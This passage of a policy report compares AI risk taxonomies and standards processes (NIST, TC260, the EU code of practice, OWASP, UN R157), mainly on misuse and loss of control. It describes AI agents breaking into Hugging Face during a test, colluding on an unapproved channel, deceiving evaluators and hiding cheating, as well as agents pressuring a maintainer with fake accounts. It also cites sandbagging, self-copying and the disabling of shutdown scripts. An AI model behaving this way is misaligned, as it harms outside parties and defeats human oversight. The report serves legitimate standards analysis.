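In Version 2.0, TC260 paired specific risks with technical countermeasures, which people who write requirements should welcome. For example, to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, it said developers should leave sensitive data out of training. But the pairing helps only if the countermeasure is substantive. For the risk that criminals will train malicious models from open-source ones, TC260 proposed that developers strengthen their assessment of how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer reasonably find unsatisfying.

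### Loss of control

NIST's stated reason for leaving out loss of control is that it limited the profile to risks with an existing base of empirical evidence in 2024 and excluded speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems. There are good reasons for this rule. A company with a small compliance team can't prepare for every imagined risk, and in mid-2024 researchers had little more than laboratory demonstrations of AI systems resisting control.

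NIST did not apply the rule consistently. Its first entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though NIST reports there that language models had so far given would-be attackers minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, and that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. It presumably kept the entry because the harm would be so large. The same reasoning could have justified including loss of control. The interim *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists loss of control among the risks from malfunction, and NIST took its suggested grouping of risks partly from that report. NIST had therefore probably seen the idea and decided against it.

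The EU code requires providers always to assess four risks, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code's glossary adds detail on loss of control. Its definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. Its definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees, and mentions a model that copies itself out of secure storage.

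But the code leaves the scenarios to the providers, who have to work out how each systemic risk might come about. This helps because a provider knows its model better than any committee does and can update a scenario in a week. It also means the company under assessment writes its own reference cases. Even a provider that takes loss of control seriously could imagine only the versions that its existing safeguards would stop.

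In version 2.0, TC260 listed human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI. It called for controls at critical stages that leave the final decision with people, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. According to China Daily, TC260 was warning of a rather remote danger, that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control.

Version 3.0 is much more concrete. TC260's entry on behaviour that departs from expectations describes models that get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, refuse instructions, or acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task. A box beside it cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that broke out of a test to improve their scores and entered real systems. Another entry covers agents that form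 the intention to carry out a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate task, and then carry it out. Models could do these things without being self-aware, as long as they were capable, had access to other machines and prioritised the task over the rules.

OWASP's tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", is harder to classify. The software company Auth0 paraphrases it as compromised agents that depart from their intended scope, which suggests tampering. A personal site, felipepenha, paraphrases it as loss of control or unsafe behaviour that emerges without tampering. The two versions call for different requirements. Good access control might be enough if an outsider has to corrupt the agent first, but it will do little about an agent that goes wrong on its own. Since two technically knowledgeable readers interpret the heading so differently, a committee probably would too.

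### How often other authors name the two dangers

The MIT AI Risk Repository gives some idea of how common these two concerns are outside standards work. Slattery and colleagues describe its first version in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched for documents that classify AI risks, selected 43 and extracted 777 risks from them. They then coded each risk by cause and by domain. The causal codes record whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain codes place the risk in one of seven domains, which are divided into 23 subdomains. The coders tried to record each risk as the source document presented it, without adding inferences of their own.

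One of the seven domains covers malicious actors and misuse, and about two-thirds of the 43 documents include a risk from it. Loss of control has no domain of its own. The closest match is a subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which a little under half of the documents mention. Much of this gap comes from comparing a whole domain with a single subdomain. Just over half of the documents include the misuse subdomain that covers cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm.

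By this measure, the literature mentions loss of control almost as often as the most serious kinds of misuse. Nearly half of the comparable documents included it by 2024, so obscurity does not explain its absence from the NIST and MLCommons lists. NIST gives a reason for leaving it out. MLCommons most likely omits it because its testers grade answers to prompts, and an answer seldom shows whether anyone could stop the system.

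These percentages do not rank risks by importance. Authors borrow from one another's risk lists, so ten mentions may go back to a single original argument. The repository also gives a document the same weight whether it studies a risk at length or mentions it in one line. The number of extracted risks depends on how finely authors divide their subject. NIST spreads misuse over six entries and the EU code puts loss of control in one, but that does not make misuse six times as serious. Nor does a mention record how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. TC260 tried to deal with severity separately in version 2.0, which, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

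### Three events in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 allow a rough test of the lists.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 reported in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that the agents also deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

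Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

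The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), about a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

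A fair test of each list is what a standards writer could have done with it in June 2026, before the events were public. Anyone who knows what happened can find a heading that covers it, because a phrase like "risks to safety" covers nearly everything. Hindsight also makes the missing details look more obvious than they were. The June cutoff excludes version 3.0 of the Chinese framework, which TC260 published in September and whose box on models that enter real systems appears to describe these events.

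The writer would have learned from the NIST profile that AI can automate finding and exploiting security flaws, and might have required developers to make their systems refuse hacking requests. The AILuminate categories would have led to much the same requirement. It would not have helped, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the three tests were exercises in which hacking was the assigned task.

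OWASP's list is about agents, but most of its entries need an attacker, and these events had none apart from the AI systems themselves. For example, the entry on communication between agents covers messages that an outsider forges or intercepts, whereas the problem in July was that the agents could exchange messages at all. The "Rogue Agents" entry fits if felipepenha's reading is right, but not if Auth0's is.

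Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework listed loss of control as a risk, and its call for human decisions at critical stages was relevant to the Hugging Face case. But a writer who pictured a self-aware machine that wants its freedom would probably have focused mostly on the emergency switch, which is of limited use when the operators haven't noticed that anything is wrong. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how they would be graded, a much more ordinary motive, and the useful requirements would have been ordinary too: checking that the test environment is cut off from the internet, and monitoring what the agents send to one another.

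Of these lists, the EU code covers misuse and loss of control best. It names both loss of control and cyber offence, and its definition of deception covers models that evade oversight. A provider's use of its own model counts as use, and the duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, so a laboratory test is not clearly out of scope. However, the code does not include the scenario of an AI system attacking a third party while under evaluation. Only the providers' own risk assessments could show whether anyone had written such a scenario.

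The label "loss of control" also doesn't quite fit. In all three cases AI systems acted against the intentions of the people responsible, but those people may have been able to stop them readily once they knew. The events certainly don't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. They look more like early stages of a loss of control, or near misses. A list that includes only the final state may lead readers to ignore the earlier stages, when a standard could still make a difference.

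Three of the five lists available in June had a heading that fitted the events, counting OWASP's, which is a doubtful fit. None described the scenario. Three events are a small sample, and all came from cybersecurity tests by organisations that chose to publish the results, so a list that covered them poorly might still cover fraud well.

### Incident reports as reference cases

Once the events were public, they became reference cases much faster than new cases enter the ISO/IEC catalogue. TC260 had published its box by 14 September. According to Xinhua's notice of the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 organised the work with a state research academy, a technical centre of the internet regulator, other research institutes and companies. A week later, the UN's scientific panel reviewed the July break-in in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human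 Control*.

Public databases of AI incidents could supply such cases routinely. The EU code already requires providers to review these databases, along with police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, to identify serious incidents. A provider whose own model is involved in such an incident must report the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. A first report is due within two days of the provider learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

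An incident report like this would make a better reference case for a safety requirement than most entries in the ISO/IEC catalogue. Whoever fills it in has to explain what went wrong and who suffered, and can't write "none", as some of the catalogue's contributors did. But standards writers may never see these reports. Providers send them to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, and the code's publication rules cover summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, with no mention of incident reports.

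In a broadcast report carried by China National Radio, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance proposed that industry organisations publish collections of AI safety cases for companies to consult. The organisations would also pass on news of incidents and bring users and security firms together to write standards, perhaps including national ones. This is an unusually direct route from cases to requirements, but it would also let firms that sell security products choose the cases, and they may prefer problems that their products solve.

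Any incident database omits incidents that nobody noticed, a particular problem with AI systems that hide what they do. A database that requires actual harm would also have to exclude the UK institute's case. The EU code partly allows for this by asking providers to include relevant patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Totals are also hard to interpret. The news aggregator ClawBeat's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds* (2026) repeated a Guardian headline from late August, but a rise in reports could mean that agents misbehave more, that more people use them, or that more people are looking for incidents.

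The most serious gap is that an incident database cannot contain an event that has not happened. A committee that worked only from incidents in 2024 would have had no break-in by AI agents to consider. NIST's evidence rule had the same effect, and OWASP's practice of designing entries around known cases risks it too. This matters little for most products, because the first accident is usually small enough to learn from, but it matters more where the first accident could be very large, as with weapons or an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

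Committees could learn more from an incident by changing its details. The UK institute did something like this when it replayed its own case. It told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The replay therefore also showed that a requirement to give the model this information would probably have failed. A committee could ask what would happen if the target were a hospital, if the agents concealed their messages, or if the operators had no way to disconnect them. No database has those cases, so the committee would have to write them itself.

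## Tracing requirements back to reference cases

A committee has to turn its scenarios into requirements, and outsiders can trace that step only where the drafters left a record of it. Sometimes the drafters follow a procedure for deriving requirements from cases, which can be called influence by design. Influence by citation occurs when the finished document mentions a catalogue, although a line in a bibliography may mean only that one expert had heard of the catalogue. Influence by omission occurs when nobody writes a requirement because no case showed a need for it. Omission matters most for misuse and loss of control, and it is the hardest to prove because a clause can be missing for many reasons.

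### A car cuts in

The clearest example of influence by design is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and brake a car on a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

One of the drafters' scenarios is a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the system must avoid a collision if the other car holds its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if the time to collision (TTC) is long enough:

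TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference in speed between the two cars, and TTC is the gap between them divided by that difference. Timing starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking.

The formula comes from a standard braking calculation. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v_rel² / (2 × 6) to eliminate the difference in speed, v_rel. It also travels a little further before the brakes take effect, a delay the drafters set at 0.35 seconds. Dividing the total distance by v_rel gives the formula.

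Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car pulls in at 24 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, so the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. At 10 m/s that is a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is 12 metres, the system has to avoid the crash. If it is 11 metres, the system must still try to reduce the danger, but under the formula it no longer has to avoid the crash.

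In an appendix of guidance, the drafters also describe how they expect an attentive human driver to react. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that the other car is a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². Engineers simulate this driver when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, and when the car ahead swerves away to reveal an obstacle. The system should avoid any crash that the simulated driver would avoid.

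In the example above, the simulated driver would use up about 21 metres between noticing the other car and matching its speed. The automated car has about 19 metres, made up of 7.2 while the sideways movement is visible and 11.8 from the formula. The formula therefore seems to require slightly more of the automated car than of the driver, though the two calculations don't start from exactly the same moment.

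The choice of simulated driver matters as much as the choice of scenario. The driver in this simulation only brakes, so a crash that a good driver could have avoided by steering round the other car counts as unavoidable, and the guidance does not require the system to avoid it.

Much of the early drafting came from the industry that would have to comply. GlobalAutoRegs's list of papers on *UN Regulation No. 157* shows that CLEPA, which represents automotive suppliers, and OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, proposed definitions and other text in January 2019. Germany wrote a consolidated draft, and a day later the two bodies produced a version with their own input. The driver's reaction times come mainly from Japanese research and data. The papers' titles do not show who first suggested the cut-in scenario, but GlobalAutoRegs lists a February 2020 paper on the motivation for it,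 so someone evidently thought it needed justification. Even after adoption, a proposal to clarify *UN R157* dealt with how to interpret "anticipated" time to collision in this scenario.

The numerical duties leave out several situations. A separate clause protects a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, but not one who steps out from behind a broken-down lorry. Cyclists have no clause of their own, because drivers may use the system only on roads closed to cyclists and pedestrians. The formula does not cover a car that brakes as it cuts in, although drivers often do this. For these situations the drafters left only a general duty to minimise risk. They also limited the first version to passenger cars to finish on time, and the industry later asked to extend it to other vehicles. A loaded lorry may not be able to brake at 6 m/s², so a different reference vehicle could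 have produced a different number.

The evidence that the scenario influenced the requirement is about as strong as it can be, since anyone can calculate the threshold from the scenario by hand. The method might transfer to AI agents, at least in part. A committee could specify a scenario in which an agent obtains a password for a machine it is not allowed to use, and an operator checks alerts every ten minutes. It could then require the system to pause the agent before the agent can do serious damage in those ten minutes. But nobody has the equivalent of braking tables for agents. A car's stopping distance can be calculated from physics, but the harm an agent can do in ten minutes depends on the model, its permissions and the systems it connects to.

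### 437 requirements become 35

NIST used cases on a larger scale for big data, meaning data sets too large or fast-moving for ordinary databases. Its public working group collected 51 use cases and generated requirements from them, according to StandICT.eu's *NIST Big Data Interoperability Framework*. The group first extracted 437 requirements from the individual cases, then merged them into 35 general requirements that did not depend on any vendor or technology (NIST, 2015).

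The working group also recorded which cases each general requirement came from, so a reader can trace most requirements back and see whose needs they reflect. The cases were unevenly spread across fields, with ten from healthcare and the life sciences, ten from environmental and polar science, and one from energy.

The loss of detail from merging is clearest in security and privacy, where about 45 specific requirements became two general ones: to protect the security and privacy of sensitive data, and to support isolated environments, access control and authentication according to policy. A contributor who described military surveillance from the air was worried that the enemy might learn what the watchers could see. A hospital worries that someone might read its patients' records. Both concerns fit under "protect sensitive data", but the merged wording leaves out who the adversary is, what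 he wants and what he already has. Neither concern covers the people on the ground whom the aircraft is watching, who did not submit a case.

The working group had good reason to merge the requirements. Nobody can build a system to 437 requirements, many of them near-duplicates, and a general requirement also covers applications that nobody submitted. For example, a requirement to protect sensitive data applies even to attackers no contributor imagined, but it doesn't help an engineer check that the protection works. The working group could have kept the general requirements and still given engineers a way to test them by attaching one difficult case to each.

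ISO and IEC published a similar collection. iTeh's *Information technology — Big data reference architecture* says it consolidates requirements from the cases into system design needs. SC 42's experts borrowed from the collection for their form, but their AI catalogue has no equivalent of the 437 requirements or the merging. Although the big-data work is good evidence that cases can produce requirements, it gives little reason to think the AI cases did.

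### Security controls for predictive AI

NIST is now trying something closer to AI standards, a set of security controls organised by use case. An overlay is a selection from SP 800-53, NIST's widely used catalogue of security and privacy controls, adapted to one kind of technology. The project was called COSAiS, for "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", until October 2026, when NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* renamed it. The new title reflects a presidential order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

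NIST proposes five broad use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that staff planned the project after feedback at a workshop. They also invited interested people to comment in an online group. Organisations may use as much or as little of the voluntary overlays as they like.

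Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to issue a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for predictive AI and planned to follow it with a draft by the end of June. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October, the outline was still the latest item listed on the project's page.

For predictive AI, NIST's staff chose two business workflows. In one, a model reads sensor data from machinery, predicts failures and orders repairs. In the other, a model scans job applicants' résumés, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. The earlier concept paper had four cases, which NIST cut to two by letting each cover both a model on the organisation's own computers and one that another company hosts.

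The staff then match known attacks from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in SP 800-53. Next, they identify the controls that an organisation with moderate security needs should already have. Finally, they tailor the selection to the use case.

The outline has 11 controls as worked examples and lists 48 more under consideration. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, including one to stop attackers from extracting information about the model through its boundary. An organisation that relied on that baseline would have missed these six, so the exercise changes which controls apply.

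It is less clear that the two workflows changed anything. Each of the 11 examples cites one or more attacks from the taxonomy, but none mentions a résumé, an applicant, a sensor or a repair. The template has a place for the attack's identifier but not for the use case. The type of AI and the list of attacks against it determined which controls were selected. The workflows may have had more influence on the 48 controls still under consideration. Consent and special categories of personal data are relevant to job applicants but hardly to a pump. Another control restricts inputs to trusted sources, which suits factory sensors but would be hard to apply to résumés from the public. NIST has not explained why each control is on the list, so this is a guess from the names, and the finished overlay may explain the connection.

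The outline suggests a way to work with a catalogue that has no attackers in it, which is to combine its cases with a taxonomy that does. Like the cases in TR 24030, NIST's recruitment case is described without any attackers. Once someone combines it with the taxonomy, it would be easy to think of an applicant who hides instructions in a résumé to fool the screening software.

But recruitment also shows that requirements depend heavily on what the drafters ask about a case. NIST's overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they mainly protect the employer, whose model someone might corrupt or steal. A perfectly secure model can still reject an applicant because of her age, but the overlays only hint at this harm, in a remark that small changes to a system can introduce bias. Under EU law, the same case leads to duties on data quality and human oversight,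 mostly to protect the applicant.

NIST plans to finish the overlay on agents last of the five volumes. The series is due to be completed in 2027 if there is money, so the case closest to the events at Hugging Face would be covered only after predictive maintenance. The order is practical, because predictive AI is older, the attacks on it are better understood, and the staff wanted to try the method on something manageable. The developers' overlay would also draw on NIST's work on malicious use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the staff may map controls to its draft guidance on misuse of the most capable models, "resources pending".

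### Agents at the office

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), is working on how computers should identify AI agents and decide what to let them do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST staff proposed three use cases, all inside organisations. In one, agents help office staff with calendars, policy documents and decisions. In another, they analyse security information and recommend or take action. In the third, they write and deploy software.

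In the paper, NIST's staff asked good questions about control: how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to keep a tamper-proof log of those actions, and how to limit the damage after an attacker has given it false instructions. An answer to any of these would help protect against a loss of control as well as an outside attacker.

Booth and colleagues explicitly limited the project to enterprise cases because organisations have more control and visibility there. They deferred external agents from untrusted sources and said that later work could address agents that face the public or belong to individuals.

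This is a sensible way to start a laboratory project, because a demonstration needs systems that the staff can set up. It is a worrying way to choose reference cases for safety, because it selects the agents that are easiest to control. In the July break-in, the agents were OpenAI's own, and better identification and logging might have exposed their message board sooner. For Hugging Face, they were external agents from a source it had no reason to trust, which is the case the paper sets aside.

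*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description, puts the number of formal responses at over 600. One of them, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, points out that the three cases leave out agents that deal directly with consumers, such as AI companions, and cites lawsuits and new insurance exclusions as evidence of harm. It also proposes a fourth use case, in which an agent would need a certificate of safe behaviour before anyone authorised it. This is a safeguard rather than an application, and it would benefit whoever issued the certificates, but the objection about consumers does not depend on it.

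It is too early to tell whether the comments changed the list. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second in a series of posts on the subject. If the NCCoE now issues a project description, anyone can compare it with the three original cases to see how the comments affected the list, which outsiders can rarely do.

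### What SC 42 takes from its own catalogue

TR 24030 has had less visible influence on standards than its compilers hoped. Its most substantial influence is on ISO/IEC 5338, SC 42's 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which has an annex of observations based on the catalogue's cases. The annex must be based on an earlier version of the catalogue, because the current version, with 81 cases, came out in 2024.

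The annex is only informative, so the standard's requirements are complete without it. The body of the standard mostly adapts processes from two older standards for systems and software engineering, which apply as readily to aircraft and payroll software as to AI. The cases may have helped the writers check that those processes suited AI systems, or see where to add something.

SC 27's security and privacy report, TR 27563, relies on the catalogue much more heavily, but as a technical report it contains no requirements either. A later standard could base requirements on it. TR 24030 would then have influenced those requirements indirectly, through TR 27563, and very few readers would notice.

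A citation is good evidence that standards writers consulted the catalogue, but only weak evidence that it changed what they wrote. A committee's record of comments would settle the question if it showed that an expert objected to a clause because it failed on, say, case 27, and that the editors changed the clause as a result. Committees normally keep these records internal. A missing citation doesn't prove that the catalogue had no influence, because an engineer can use a case remembered from a meeting without citing it.

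### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act has far more power than any technical catalogue. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. If a system's intended purpose is on the list, its provider normally has to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act classifies AI safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk under a separate rule.

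Annex III and the ISO/IEC catalogue have little in common. Manufacturing, the second-largest domain among the catalogue's 81 cases, is not one of Annex III's eight areas. The catalogue's automatic marking system matches a use listed under education, and "Loan in 7 minutes" probably matches credit scoring. But recruitment, another Annex III use, appears in none of the catalogue's titles.

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III or change them without asking Parliament for a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, whether its effects are reversible, and whether it has already caused harm or serious concern. It may take account of documented allegations to the authorities. These questions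 are much better for finding dangerous cases than those SC 42 gave its contributors.

The Commission can add use cases only within the eight existing areas. It could add a new way of monitoring employees, for example, but not a general category for agents that have access to other people's computers. Only legislators could create a new area, although the Commission must periodically examine whether one is needed.

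The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk uses. Annex III leaves plenty of room for argument, because a provider can claim that its system performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. An example that classifies software for sorting job applications as high-risk or not could settle the matter for hundreds of companies.

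The Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for these examples. Commission officials had reviewed JTC 21's drafts a year before that deadline, although the examples would naturally come first. Any reference cases the drafters used at that stage therefore did not come from the guidelines. The Commission and the committee can still align the examples with the standards, though the first standard, on quality management, already has legal effect.

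The 2026 amendments leave more time for this, since the postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Outside the harmonised standards

The Commission's request to JTC 21, first made in 2023, covers the requirements for high-risk systems, quality management and the procedures for checking conformity. The standards therefore do not cover uses that are missing from the legal lists. The following table, slightly simplified, shows this for some of the systems discussed so far.

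| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Software that screens job applicants | Normally yes | — |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Normally yes | — |
| Turbine-blade inspector | No, unless it is a safety component of a listed product or of critical infrastructure | Ordinary product and workplace law |
| Office agent that writes software and logs in to other machines | No, unless someone puts it to a listed use | Some transparency duties, and general law |
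| The general-purpose model underneath the agent | A separate category | Duties for model providers, with the code of practice |
| Phishing tool that a criminal runs | No | Criminal law |
| Model under test in a laboratory, before release | Largely outside the Act as a system | Possibly the code of practice, for the most advanced models |
| Military system | Outside the Act | Other national and international law |

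The harmonised standards do not normally cover either the blade inspector or the networked agent, the two systems introduced at the start of the first section. This hardly matters for the blade inspector, but it does for the agent, because its most serious dangers depend on what it can access and not on what its owner bought it for.

There are fair arguments for a short list. Legislators dealt with the most capable models separately, and fraud and hacking were crimes long before the AI Act. A list of everything dangerous would also impose heavy paperwork on many harmless products. But a gap in technical requirements remains, because engineers can't learn from a criminal statute how to test whether an agent stays inside its permissions.

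For systems on the list, the Act requires providers to consider risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so JTC 21's standards have to cover misuse in some form. A committee could write good requirements about dishonest brokers who game a credit score, but it has no mandate to write them for a chatbot that helps a broker forge payslips.

This is the strongest evidence of influence by omission, because the link is set in law. A use that is not listed creates no high-risk duty, and the standards request does not cover it. Nobody can show such a link for TR 24030 or NIST's overlays. A standard on AI risk might lack a clause on hijacked trucks because the truck convoy was dropped from the catalogue, because the experts thought existing vehicle rules covered the problem, or because the committee ran out of time. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need a comparable committee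 that was given the case.

### Requirements that needed no catalogue

Many requirements for AI have no recorded case behind them. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, has the same main clauses as ISO's standards for quality, the environment and information security: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. Its writers started from a template that predates the AI committee and added what was specific to AI. EN 18286 follows an article of the AI Act that lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. An auditor can trace most clauses in both standards to their origin without knowing of any AI application.

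This weakens the claim that whoever chooses the cases controls the standard. If a committee takes its clauses from a template or a statute, adding 50 misuse cases to a catalogue might not change a word of them. Someone still has to choose cases, though. Under a management-system standard, a company has to identify its own risks, and it will do so with some system and some kind of accident in mind. The company then makes the choice instead of the committee, and outsiders see even less of it.

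Some experienced standards writers doubt that publishing use cases is worth the trouble. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) oversees the technical work of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols. In a 2016 statement, the IESG warned that perfecting and publishing support documents, including use cases, can use up scarce effort and delay the solution. It supported groups that started on the solution early, without first finishing a problem statement, use cases and requirements in turn. The IESG takes a friendlier tone in the current version, *Support Documents in IETF Working Groups* (2023), and accepts that such documents can help a group agree on its scope and guide it towards suitable solutions.

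The steering group objects to polishing the documents, not to thinking about cases. TR 24030 shows the danger, since its second edition was out of date when it appeared. A working list that the experts amended each month would have included chat assistants by early 2023.

But this speed has a drawback for AI standards. Protocol designers can often find a missing case by running the code and watching it fail, and most of their discussion takes place on public mailing lists, where anyone can look up what they had in mind. AI committees that keep their working papers private have no such substitute for published cases. If they also stop publishing their cases, a person who suspects that nobody considered a hostile user will have only the finished clauses to check.

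## How risk lists changed between drafts

When drafters publish each version of a risk list, outsiders can see which risks they added, moved or dropped, and compare the changes with what people had asked for. The clearest example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, each listing the risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The code is not a standard, but the drafters expected it to serve until a harmonised standard for these models exists, so its list could become the starting point for one.

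### Who wrote the code and who could comment

Thirteen experts drafted the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explain that the European Commission's AI Office chose all thirteen for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the one on technical safeguards. By the chairs' account, the drafters were independent, unlike the vehicle makers and suppliers who proposed much of the early text on automated lane keeping.

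Only registered participants and observers, about 1,000 in total according to Euronews (2025), could send written comments. The chairs received 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Commenters had only until noon on 28 November to respond to the first draft, published that month, and until 15 January to respond to the second, published in December.

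The AI Office collected the comments through a survey. The response to the first draft published by ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, shows that participants rated how far they agreed with each measure and could then comment in their own words. They were reacting to an existing list. But the chairs also invited additions in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), where they asked which risks to prioritise for the list and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Neither kind of image became a risk that every provider must assess.

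### Four versions of the list

In the table, "weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Risks every provider must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Providers may add others, such as major accidents |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; weapons; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must consider a second list, which includes privacy |
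| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination moves to the second list, now for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must look for five broad types of risk, with discrimination among the examples |

Loss of control was on the list from the start, so it was not added in response to comments on a draft. Someone may have asked for it in the initial consultation, but the drafters had other reasons to include it. Recital 110, in the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and Bengio's own report covers the subject.

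The loss-of-control entry grew with each draft. In November it was one line about being unable to control powerful autonomous models. In December the chairs renamed it, merged automated AI research into it and added behaviours such as evading oversight. In March the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the old name and added self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. It also noted that loss of control could result from deliberate modification of a model or attempts to bypass its safeguards. The final wording, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, still lists causes such as misalignment and power-seeking but no longer mentions people who tamper with a model. Only the March draft explicitly covered cases that are both misuse and loss of control, such as a criminal removing a model's safeguards and then being unable to stop it.

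Cyber offence and weapons stayed on the list throughout, but after the first draft the chairs dropped a useful list of ways in which risks differ, including who drives them (a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody in particular) and whether anyone intends the harm. A provider who went through those options for cyber offence would have had to consider both a hacker who uses a model and a model that hacks on its own. The final entry covers risks from "enabling" large cyberattacks and gives the example of lower barriers for malicious actors, so a provider might well think only of the human hacker and overlook cases like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents had no such person behind them.

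The chairs named large-scale fraud only once, in March, as an example of harmful manipulation. The example was gone by July, but the final entry includes deception and personalised targeting, so it is still broad enough to cover such fraud.

### How discrimination became optional

In December the chairs limited the discrimination entry to illegal discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, for instance when many organisations use the model to make automated decisions about people. They excluded intentional misuse, so the entry would not have covered an employer who tells a model to reject older applicants. In March they removed discrimination from the main list. A provider then had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced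 models.

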